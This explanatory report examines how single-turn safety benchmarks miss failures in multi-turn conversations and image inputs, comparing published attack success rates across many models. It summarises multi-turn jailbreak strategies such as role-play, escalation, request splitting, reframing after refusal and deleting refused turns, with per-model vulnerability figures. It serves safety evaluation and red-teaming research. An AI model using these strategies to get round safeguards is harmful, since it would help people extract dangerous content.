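# Why single-turn text safety scores miss failures in long conversations and with image inputs

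## What a single-turn text safety score measures

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. A safety benchmark is a standard test of that training. Testers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, count how often it complies, and publish the result as a percentage or a grade. Developers use these scores to find weak spots, buyers use them to compare models, and policymakers use them to write standards.

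Many of these figures come from single-turn tests, which consist of one user message and one model reply, with no earlier conversation. Cisco (2026) describes three widely used benchmarks, HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM, as single-turn by design. But people also talk with models over many messages and send them photographs and screenshots. A model that refuses a request on its own might comply when the same request comes at the end of a long conversation or with an image. If so, a single-turn text score makes the model look safer than it is. Testing whether this happens often enough to matter requires being clear about what the score counts.

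### Requests, replies, a judge and a percentage

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, one of the best-known sets of harmful requests. They summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and used the summary to write 510 harmful "behaviours", from cybercrime to harassment. They dropped or rewrote requests that many people might make for good reasons, since developers probably wouldn't want a model to refuse those. Of the behaviours, 400 are text only and 110 pair a line of text with an image.

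An attack method first turns each behaviour into one or more messages (the simplest method just asks). The model then writes one reply to each message, with its randomness switched off so that the same message always gets the same reply. Finally, a judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a violation, marks each reply 1 for a violation or 0 otherwise. For most behaviours the judge is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned; for copyright, a program checks whether the protected text appears in the reply. If k of N messages get a forbidden reply, the attack success rate (ASR) is k/N. ASR is the violation rate, the share of tests in which the reply breaks the safety policy, for tests that deliberately try to obtain a forbidden reply.

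Small choices in test design can change ASR a lot. Under HarmBench's rules, malware that doesn't work still counts as a success for the attacker, because replies are judged on whether the model attempted the task, regardless of quality. ASR therefore measures how often a model complies more than how dangerous its replies are. Mazeika and colleagues also found that in earlier work, where testers judged replies by matching set phrases, ASR could change by up to 30 percent depending only on the maximum reply length.

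A single-turn attack can still take a lot of effort. One of the 18 attack methods in HarmBench takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to tune a single message against a small model. All that work happens before the test, and the judge still scores one message and one reply. This effort is called the search budget, meaning how many turns, retries and restarts a tester may use before a test counts as failed. It varies separately from the test's format, which matters a good deal when comparing formats.

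AILuminate, made by the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, uses the same method but assumes a different attacker. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe an official set of 12,000 text prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. The prompts imitate "naive" users, who ask directly, and "knowledgeable" users, who add a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Neither type represents an expert who adapts to the model's replies, and Ghosh and colleagues write that such an expert would get a substantially higher unsafe rate. Several judge models jointly label each reply, and the score is the percentage they label as violating.

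MLCommons converts the percentage into a grade. A system earns Excellent if at most 0.1 percent of its replies are violations. The other four grades compare the system's violation rate with that of a reference, which is the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. Very Good means at most half the reference's rate, Good means up to one and a half times, Fair means up to three times, and Poor means anything higher. If the reference violates in 4 percent of tests (an invented figure), a system graded Good could have a rate between 2 and 6 percent. The same system could later drop a grade without changing if the reference improves. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system has yet earned Excellent.

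A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test like this, but it would be useless. Some newer scores penalise over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. A violation rate alone can't show whether one model violates less than another because it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only because it has a lower refusal threshold, meaning it refuses requests that look less suspicious.

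### What AILuminate has added since version 1.0

Ghosh and colleagues left conversations and images to future versions of the benchmark. Partial support for images has since been added, but none for conversations. The Safety benchmark itself is still text-only, and MLCommons still describes it as supporting one human prompt and one machine response.

MLCommons tested image inputs in a separate draft benchmark, Jailbreak v0.5. It first scores models on plain prompts, then rewrites those prompts with publicly known attack techniques and reports the drop in the safety score, which it calls the Resilience Gap. MLCommons tested 39 text models on 1,200 prompts and five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 400 prompts. The score fell by an average of 19.81 percent for text and 25.27 percent for text with images.

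The difference between those two averages can't be attributed to the image alone, because the models and the requests also differ. MLCommons took the image prompts from another test set, which has five hazard categories instead of twelve and combines pictures and text that are harmless alone but hazardous together. Isolating the effect of a format requires a paired evaluation, which tests the same models in two formats and reports both rates.

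The judge also makes errors. MLCommons reports a false-safe rate of 17.1 percent and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7 percent. If the second figure means that the judge marks 29.7 percent of acceptable replies as violations, then a model that never broke the policy would still show a violation rate of about 30 percent. MLCommons considers these error rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

The documentation is slightly inconsistent about conversations. MLCommons lists single-turn interaction among the draft's limitations, but its description of the method includes "multi-turn setups" among the ways of rewriting a prompt. Each rewritten prompt gets one response, so these setups are probably conversations scripted inside a single message rather than exchanges in which the model responds turn by turn.

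MLCommons is developing a fuller image benchmark, with a first release to researchers planned for summer 2026 (*The Performance and Representation Gap*, 2026). A pilot set of more than 7,000 text-and-image prompts is also in development (*Expanding AILuminate*). For now, most of the test material is text. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 test prompts across the whole AILuminate family and 477 test images. MLCommons lists four AILuminate lines (Safety, Jailbreak, Agentic and Multimodal) and no separate one for conversation.

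### Interaction formats as strata

An interaction format is the form in which a request reaches the model, such as a single text message, a conversation, or text with an image. Conversations are multi-turn, meaning the user sends several messages and each reply depends on what came before. Some involve escalation, in which the conversation starts harmlessly and moves step by step towards a forbidden request.

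Statisticians call a part of a population with its own rate a stratum. If each interaction format is a stratum, the overall violation rate V is the sum, over all formats, of each format's share w times its violation rate r:

V = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Every request belongs to exactly one format, and the formats' shares add up to 1. Conversations that contain an image therefore need their own format, which the example below leaves out. All numbers in the example are invented.

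| Interaction format | Share of requests (invented) | Violation rate (invented) | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single text message | 60% | 2% | 1.2 points |
| Text conversation | 30% | 20% | 6.0 points |
| Text with an image | 10% | 10% | 1.0 point |
| All formats | 100% | | 8.2% |

A single-turn text score would show 2 percent here, while the overall rate is 8.2. Subtracting the text rate from V shows where the missing 6.2 points come from:

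V − r₁ = w₂(r₂ − r₁) + w₃(r₃ − r₁) = 0.30 × 18 + 0.10 × 8 = 6.2

Each term is a share times a gap, so it is large only when both are sizeable. If conversations and images each made up only 1 percent of requests, the overall rate would be 2.26 percent, and the text score would be close enough to it for most purposes, even though the model failed in a fifth of conversations. If images make a model more cautious, the image term is negative and lowers the overall rate relative to the text score.

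Testers measure these rates on harmful requests, so the weights should be shares of harmful requests, not of all traffic. A V of 8.2 percent would mean that the model complies with about 8 of every 100 harmful requests, not that 8 of every 100 chats go wrong.

### Average use, worst format, determined attacker

People use safety scores to answer different questions. Someone estimating how much harm a model does across all its users wants the average failure rate over real use, which is 8.2 percent for the invented model above. A company about to launch a product built around long conversations cares much less about that average than about the failure rate in the worst format, which is 20 percent.

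Neither figure measures how well a model resists a determined attacker, who picks the format and tries again after a refusal. Retrying can work even in plain text. At a violation rate of 2 percent, fifty independent tries would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real tries aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. But Ghosh and colleagues report an exploratory study in which PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the attacker's cost, which may be a better measure of this kind of resistance.

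AILuminate comes closest to measuring the average over real use, since its prompts imitate ordinary malicious or vulnerable users. Its score still isn't really that average, even within the text stratum, because contractors wrote the prompts and every hazard category has the same number of them, whereas real users presumably ask about some hazards far more than others. HarmBench uses optimised attacks, so its score is closer to a determined attacker's success rate. When two published scores for a model differ, both may be correct measurements of different things.

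### The argument that the score overstates safety

The complaint about single-turn text scores comes down to four premises:

1. The score comes only from single text messages.
2. Violation rates are higher in other formats.
3. Those formats carry enough use, or enough harm, to matter.
4. Readers take the score to describe the whole system.

Each of them could be false, and each calls for different evidence.

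A score's test protocol shows whether it covers only single-turn text, and the answer differs between scores. AILuminate's Safety grade is based only on single text messages. HarmBench is also single-turn but includes images, so only the results on its text behaviours are single-turn text scores. Some recent scores include longer conversations. For its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models, using both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Its November 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra put the chance of a break within one attempt at 1.4 percent for chemical misuse and 2.9 percent for biological misuse. Each figure pools the two kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards were weaker in conversations.

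Most of the measurement effort has gone into testing the claim that failure rates are higher in conversations and with images than in single-turn text. Paired evaluations would refute this claim if they used the same requests, the same judge and a comparable search budget, and found equal or lower rates in conversations and with images. It would also count against the claim if the gap disappeared once single-turn testers got as many tries as multi-turn testers, because the extra tries would then explain the gap better than the conversation does. The claim might be true of conversations but not images, or true of only some models.

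Usage records could refute the third premise by showing that harmful requests almost never arrive in the riskier formats, as in the 2.26 percent variant above. A fair test would also weigh severity, because a rare format might carry unusually harmful requests. The premise is needed when the score is used to estimate an average, but it is mostly unnecessary when the concern is determined attackers, who can use a format that hardly anyone else does.

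The last premise is about people, and it seems to have the least evidence behind it. Ghosh and colleagues state the single-turn limit and ask readers to interpret results strictly within the tested hazards and use cases. Yet they also want one top-level grade to help nontechnical users decide whether to release, buy or permit a system, and a reader facing a yes-or-no decision may well skip the limitations. Artificial Analysis likewise hopes its index will help decision-makers choose models. Benchmark makers have worried about this before. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts that the developers of AILuminate's predecessor listed flaws that could give readers a false sense of safety.

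"The whole system" could mean a bare model or a product with filters around it, and testers can run AILuminate on either, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without separate safety classifiers. A business that adds such filters might therefore have a safer system than the published score indicates, whereas the argument is that scores overstate safety. Interviews or procurement files would refute the premise if they showed that buyers treat a single-turn text score as only that, and run their own tests on conversations and images before they decide.

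## How much violation rates change in text conversations

In May 2026, Cisco published a paired evaluation of single messages and conversations on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Customers can use closed models online but can't download them. At least ten of the 15 did worse in conversations than on single messages, several by a wide margin. But three did much better in conversations, so single-turn scores don't always make a model look safer than it is.

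### Fifteen closed models in both formats

Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090. Cisco groups the prompts by "procedure", a template for manipulating the model, and the most successful procedure worked 37.5 percent of the time across all models. The single-turn rates are therefore already attack success rates, not just failure rates on plain requests.

For the multi-turn test, Cisco ran 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The attacker could adapt each message to the model's previous reply, and used five main strategies: adopting a role, using ambiguous wording, reframing a request after a refusal, splitting a request into parts, and escalation. Most likely a "conversation" covers one forbidden goal, and each attack is a separate attempt at that goal with a different strategy. The average of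 just under five attacks per conversation fits this reading.

An attack counted as a success if it achieved the attacker's objective. Nicholas Conley and Amy Chang, who wrote the study, analysed the success labels already in Cisco's data and didn't recheck any. They also don't report how much of the labelling was done by people, or how often reviewers agreed. They ask readers to treat the rates as valid under Cisco's own labelling rules, not as absolute rates of harm.

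These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
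| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Anthropic's four other models resembled Claude Opus 4.5, with single-turn rates of at most 3.64 percent and multi-turn rates between 12.97 and 16.20 percent. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano had multi-turn rates of 12.18 and 12.61 percent, within 15 points of their single-turn rates. The margins of error on the single-turn rates are at most about two points, so sampling noise can't explain the large gaps.

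The apparent size of the change depends on the measure. GPT-5.4's violation rate rose ninefold, or by 22 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose fourfold, or by 55 points. A ratio can be large just because the single-turn rate is tiny. The formula for the overall violation rate uses the difference in points.

The low single-turn rates also hide differences between the strongest models. The violation rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about half a point apart on single messages, but in conversations GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5.

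### The models that did better in conversations

All three Amazon Nova models failed far more often on single messages than in conversations. Nova Lite complied with nearly two thirds of the single-turn prompts, while fewer than a third of the multi-turn attacks succeeded against it. That multi-turn rate is still higher than any OpenAI or Anthropic model's, so Nova Lite isn't especially safe in conversations.

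Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off both failed on about 34 percent of single messages. In conversations, however, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest.

Cisco doesn't explain the Nova results. Perhaps Amazon's training makes the models more cautious as a conversation goes on. Or the two sets of prompts may cover different subjects. Across all models, the most successful single-turn attacks were requests for hate speech, profanity or specialised advice, whereas the highest multi-turn rate was for requests about murder. A model that readily produces profanity but usually refuses requests about violent crime could look much safer in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn one, even if conversation had no effect on it.

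Averaging the results from the two formats can hide large differences between models. The combined score in Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard gives each format half the weight, according to Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley. With the May figures, Gemini 3 Pro would score 54.3 out of 100 and Nova Lite would score 53.8. One of these models is far weaker in conversations and the other is far weaker on single messages, so a company choosing between them would want to see both rates.

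### One model with reasoning on and off

The two Grok rows in the table show the same model with reasoning turned off and on. With reasoning on, a model works through a problem before it replies. The multi-turn rate fell from 88.30 percent with reasoning off to 43.47 percent with it on, and the single-turn rate fell less, from 34.15 to 23.98 percent. Cisco kept the rest of the test the same, so this is closer to a controlled experiment than any comparison between different companies' models. But it covers only one model, and some evidence from another family of models, discussed below, contradicts it.

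Grok's gap between formats was 54 points with reasoning off and 19 with it on. The same lab made both, so its philosophy can't explain the difference. This also casts doubt on lab philosophy as an explanation of why models differ. In its blog summary of the study, Cisco observes that models with wide gaps tended to come from labs that emphasise capabilities in public, while narrower gaps were more common at labs that emphasise safety.

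### Eight open-weight models

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* before they tested closed models. All eight did worse in conversations than in single-turn tests.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
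| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Google Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

The average rate rose from 13.11 to 64.21 percent. Chang and colleagues describe the multi-turn rates as two to ten times higher, but their figures give ratios between 1.7 and 8.5.

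The single-turn test used 1,024 prompts, which the team picked at random from a private database. For the conversations, they wrote 96 malicious goals and pursued each with five strategies, usually over five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, played the attacker and also judged whether the attack had succeeded. (The paper counts 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 goals with five strategies each would already make 480 for a single model, so 499 is probably a count per model.)

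The choice of strategy mattered much less than the choice of model. Between 89 and 95 percent of attacks on Mistral Large-2 succeeded with each of the five strategies, compared with 36 to 43 percent on GPT-OSS-20b. Cisco found a similar pattern in the closed models. Escalation had the lowest average success rate of the five strategies, at 20.04 percent, although it's probably the pattern people most associate with long conversations. Role-play had the highest, at 29.89 percent. But within each strategy, success rates against the strongest and weakest models were at least 79 points apart.

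Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's small gap reflects Google's attention to alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), but it may also reflect the model's size, since Gemma-3-1B is by far the smallest in the group. A multi-turn attack counted as a success only if it achieved its goal, so a model too weak to carry out a long task could score well without being more willing to refuse. The team plans to compare different sizes of the same model in future work.

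### What the two Cisco studies leave open

The biggest uncertainty is whether models faced the same requests in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. In its summary of the closed-model study, Cisco says each model was tested "on the same prompt banks". This seems to mean only that different models, such as GPT-5.4 and Nova Lite, got the same prompts. Neither study reports that the single-turn and multi-turn banks contain the same requests.

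The single-turn and multi-turn tests probably don't use the same prompts. In the open-weight study, the single-turn prompts came from a database, while the conversations started from a separate list of 96 goals. In the closed-model study, Cisco breaks down the two formats using different sets of subject labels. The prompts may well overlap, but each study compares a model's results on two different tests.

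Some of the gap could therefore come from one exam being harder. Difficulty can't explain all of it, because a harder multi-turn exam would raise every model's rate, and the Nova rates fell by 26 to 35 points. Models must differ in what they're vulnerable to, but the data can't show whether that is conversation itself or the particular subjects and techniques in the multi-turn bank.

The prompts are also harder than ordinary harmful requests. Cisco's team chose them to balance broad coverage with a high chance of success, and included challenging prompts on violence and self-harm. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68 percent applies to this set of attacks, and doesn't mean that a quarter of people who try to misuse the model in conversation will succeed. Some of the breakdowns by subject use only five attacks per model.

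Another limit is that Cisco tested models without the filters and special instructions that companies usually add in products. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* quotes Chang as saying that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". A finished product would presumably have lower violation rates in both formats, but the gap between them could shrink or grow, depending on whether the filter reads the whole conversation or only the latest message. Sambamoorthy and colleagues add that some cloud services apply filters that testers can't switch off, so a few models in the leaderboard may have had some protection anyway.

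Finally, Cisco sells AI security. In its summary, Cisco concludes that if no model is safe under repeated attack, protection has to come from outside the model, and it points readers to its own product, AI Defense. Cisco also has a commercial tie to Anthropic, one of the developers it tested. In November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that AI Defense would use an Anthropic model for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's models had been among the strongest in Chang's study six months earlier.

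None of this shows the numbers are wrong. Cisco published the Nova reversals in full, even though they don't obviously help its sales. But outsiders can't easily repeat tests that draw on a private database, so comparisons from other teams are useful, especially those that used the same requests in both formats.

### Comparisons that use the same requests

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and widely noticed result from professional red teamers. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench to test four defences, which are ways of modifying a model to resist attacks. All four defences protected versions of the same small model, Llama 3 8B.

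The researchers first used six automated single-turn attacks and counted the defence as failing on a request if any of the six worked. They then hired people to try the same requests in a chat window. Up to three people attempted each request separately, for at most 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as a success only if human reviewers and a judge model, GPT-4o, all agreed that the reply was harmful.

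| Defence | Six automated single-turn attacks combined | Human multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 70.4% |

Li and colleagues summarise this as success rates above 70 percent against defences that reported single-digit rates under automated attack. This is fair for CYGNET, and for LAT if each automated attack is counted separately, since none succeeded more than 5.8 percent of the time. It fits RR and DERTA less well, because human attackers succeeded against RR only about half the time, and automated attacks already succeeded often against DERTA. CYGNET's zero percent rate under automated attack also comes from its developers' own paper, which may have used a different set-up.

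The requests were the same in both formats, but the attackers in the conversations were people instead of programs, they had half an hour, and someone else could start over after a failed attempt. About 8 percent of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests needed only one message, so skilled people can sometimes succeed without a longer conversation. Li and colleagues warn against treating the two columns as a one-to-one comparison, and suggest that a future study could limit human attackers to a single turn. Their results are good evidence that surviving automated single-turn attacks doesn't make a model safe against a patient person, but much weaker evidence of how much the extra turns contributed.

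A more controlled experiment from the same year found a much smaller gap. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, wrote the same attacks both as single prompts and as conversations. On average, the single prompts worked 21.0 percent of the time and the conversations 24.1 percent.

Although the average difference is small, many attacks work in only one format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation, and 8.3 percent worked only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, but a third of the time only the single prompt worked. A developer who tests only one format can therefore miss many successful attacks, even when the overall rates are similar. These models are old, so the exact percentages are probably a poor guide to current ones.

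More recently, *MultiBreak* (2026) also reported that attacks succeed more often in conversations. It compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks that pursue the same harmful goals, and found that the success rate rose with the number of turns. However, a separate program wrote the single-turn prompts, so the two sets of attacks may differ in quality.

These studies and Cisco's figures make it fairly likely that conversations raise the violation rate for many models. The size of the increase is much less certain. It ranges from about three percentage points in the most closely matched comparison to more than 50 in the least matched, and extra attempts or a lenient judge could account for part of the difference.

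### Whether single-turn rankings carry over

Some readers care less about a model's exact violation rate than about which model is safest. Single-turn scores that understated every model's rate would still help them choose if the models ranked in the same order in multi-turn conversations.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of risks to Chinese teenagers, such as meeting an online contact in person or secretly spending family money on a livestreamer. The benchmark has 715 single-turn items and 100 conversations of four user messages each. Most of the simulated users are vulnerable rather than hostile, so the results are closer to ordinary violation rates than to attack success rates.

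A judge model gave the replies in each complete conversation a single score from −2 to +2. A negative score means the tested model made the risk worse, for instance by endorsing a dangerous plan or helping with it. The user's messages followed a fixed script whatever the model replied, so no model faced a cleverer attacker than the others.

Across 13 open-weight models, the rank correlation between the two formats was 0.732. A value of 1 would mean an identical order and 0 would mean no relationship. The overall agreement is fairly strong, but several models changed place:

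| Model | Single-turn rank | Multi-turn rank | Negative scores, single-turn | Negative scores, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1 | 3 | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 2 | 6 | 20.1% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 | 8 | 22.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 2 | 26.3% | 23.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 6 | 1 | 35.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 13 | 58.9% | 93.0% |

Much of the correlation comes from four models that took the last four places in both formats. Among the other nine, the rank correlation calculated from Wang and colleagues' scores is only about 0.20. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and leaving out the weakest ones tends to lower a correlation anyway. Still, this suggests that a single-turn score is more useful for screening out very weak models than for choosing between decent ones, which is what most buyers need it for.

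The closed models show a broadly similar pattern. The rank correlation for the nine models in the first table, calculated from Cisco's rates, is 0.40. Adding the other four Claude models, which did well in both formats, raises it to between 0.50 and 0.63, depending on their exact order on single messages. In a more extreme example from medical safety, *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) reports on two models with no statistically detectable difference at baseline (p = 0.43). Under sustained pressure from the same attacker, one model's violation rate was 19 times the other's.

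Wang and colleagues also found reversals like those of the Nova models. The average share of negative scores rose from about 37 percent on single messages to 50 percent in conversations, but the share fell for four of the 13 models. GLM-4-32B improved the most, from 35.5 to 13.0 percent. These decreases are a little surprising because each conversation contains four replies, which give a model more chances to go wrong. As in Cisco's tests, the single messages and conversations contain different items, and Wang and colleagues caution that the difference in average scores doesn't measure the effect of adding turns.

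GLM-4-32B's results also complicate the finding that reasoning made Grok safer. The share of negative scores for GLM-Z1-32B, a reasoning model that the same company built from GLM-4-32B, rose from 47.4 percent on single messages to 70.0 percent in conversations. This may be because Wang and colleagues capped every reply at 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which could have cut the model off while it was still reasoning. If the cap was not the cause, the benefit that Cisco saw in Grok may depend on how a developer trains a model to reason.

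Even GLM-4-32B, the best model in conversations, got negative scores in six of the ten conversations where the user built up a relationship with it and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. Across all 13 models, 70 percent of these conversations ended with a negative score, compared with 43 percent of those in which the user's intent emerged gradually, the type closest to escalation.

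## Whether the gap comes from escalation, retries or scoring

Unlike a single-turn test, a multi-turn test lets the attacker lead up to a request gradually, react to the model's replies, try again after a refusal, and put a lot of earlier text before the final request. Only some of these need a conversation. If retries cause most of the gap, testers could expose it by sending one message ten times, but they have to test conversations if escalation causes it. Some of the gap may also come from scoring, since judges may make more mistakes on long conversations.

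### Four differences between the formats

| Test | Escalation | Adapts to replies | Extra attempts | Longer history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, sent once | No | No | No | No |
| One message, sent in ten fresh chats | No | No | Yes | No |
| Same request repeated in one chat | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed script that escalates | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Invented dialogue pasted into one message | Usually | No | No | Yes |
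| Live attacker who may start over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trying one message ten times, each in a new conversation, is still single-turn testing because no attempt follows earlier turns. But the tester gets ten chances instead of one, and if one success in ten counts as a success overall, the attack success rate may come close to a multi-turn rate.

An invented dialogue pasted into one message is also single-turn, although the model reads as much text as it would in a real conversation. The attacker has to write both sides and gets no reply until the whole dialogue has been sent.

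The turn count can also leave out retries. Some automated attackers delete a refused exchange from the history and try a different message, so the final transcript looks like one smooth escalation. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), each automated attack could use up to ten turns and ten such deletions, so someone who read only the transcripts would underestimate how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

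### What retries alone could do

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In Cisco's tests, 18.10 percent of single-turn attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would need seven independent tries for the chance of at least one success (75.3 percent) to exceed the model's multi-turn rate of 73.35 percent. The same calculation gives six tries for Claude Opus 4.5 and eleven for GPT-5.4. Attacks in Cisco's study of open-weight models usually ran for five to ten turns, so these numbers of tries are plausible, and retries could in theory explain most of the gap.

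This calculation has several problems. Cisco's multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations, so retrying with another attack doesn't raise it. Retries within an attack could raise it, such as when the attacker rewords a refused request. But the opening messages of an escalating attack are harmless, so they aren't really attempts at the forbidden request.

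The success rate depends heavily on whether it counts attacks or goals. In Cisco's tests, 24.68 percent of multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. Suppose Cisco had instead counted a goal as reached when any of five attacks on it succeeded. The rate would be about 76 percent if the attacks were independent, but could be as low as 25 percent if attacks on the same goals succeeded every time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published attack success rates count goals in this way, although the name suggests they count attacks. They say that comparing a rate that allows many tries with a rate that allows one is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

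Retries also can't explain why Amazon's Nova models did much better in conversations than on single messages, because extra tries can only raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that tries are independent. Suppose a model always complied with 18 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 82. Its rate would be 18 percent whether each request was tried once or a thousand times. Real models fall somewhere between this case and the formula. Whenever a model is more likely to comply with some requests than others, the formula overestimates the rate for the whole set after repeated tries.

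Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of retries with 100 harmful requests and two small Llama 2 models, collecting 49 replies to each request at each of 49 sampling settings. A single try succeeded about 20 percent of the time at all but the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A request with a 1 percent chance succeeds at least once in 49 tries 39 percent of the time. So two models with the same single-try score can differ a lot in how well they withstand retries.

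*MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations, also reports results for repeated tries. On an older set of scripted conversations, one of its two main judges put GPT-4.1-mini's violation rate at 1.9 percent with one try and 4.4 percent with ten. The formula for independent tries predicts 17.5 percent with ten. On the benchmark's own conversations, the rate rose from 74.8 to 88.4 percent, but the formula predicts almost exactly 100.

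Even so, plain retries can often succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with very random sampling, and got at least one success for 83 percent of them. In another team's comparison of 17 attack methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best method reached 88 percent on the same model. But many of the 160 requests are hardly harmful, such as one about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The 83 percent is therefore a reason for caution when comparing attack methods, and only weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

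Chance can also distort a comparison when each prompt is run only once, as *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* did. If a model complied half the time with each version of a request, two thirds of the requests that worked at all would seem to work in only one format. But those requests would split about evenly between the two formats. With Claude 3 Opus, attacks that worked only as a conversation outnumbered those that worked only as a single prompt by five to one, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

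### Five attack methods under the same limits

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on retries and scoring. It tests five published methods for automated multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The published success rates were hard to compare because each method's developers had used their own search budget and judge.

The loose budget kept each method's original settings, with up to 50 messages to the tested model. The tight budget allowed at most ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree that the attack had succeeded.

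These are the success rates on GPT-5:

| Method | Loose budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Loose budget, three judges | Tight budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

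Tightening the budget and requiring three judges to agree together lower the average across the five methods from 53.6 percent to 14.6 percent. Requiring the judges to agree has the larger effect, lowering the average to 23.1 percent on its own, compared with 36.6 percent for tightening only the budget.

The ranking changes too. FITD falls from second place to last, almost entirely because of the judges. XTeaming depends more on its budget, which fits a design that can restart with a new strategy when one fails. Crescendo has the lowest rate in its original setup but the second highest under both controls.

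The rates under the three-judge rule probably aren't exact either. The rule removes many false alarms, but it also discards real violations if even one judge misses them. The true rates may well lie between the two sets of figures.

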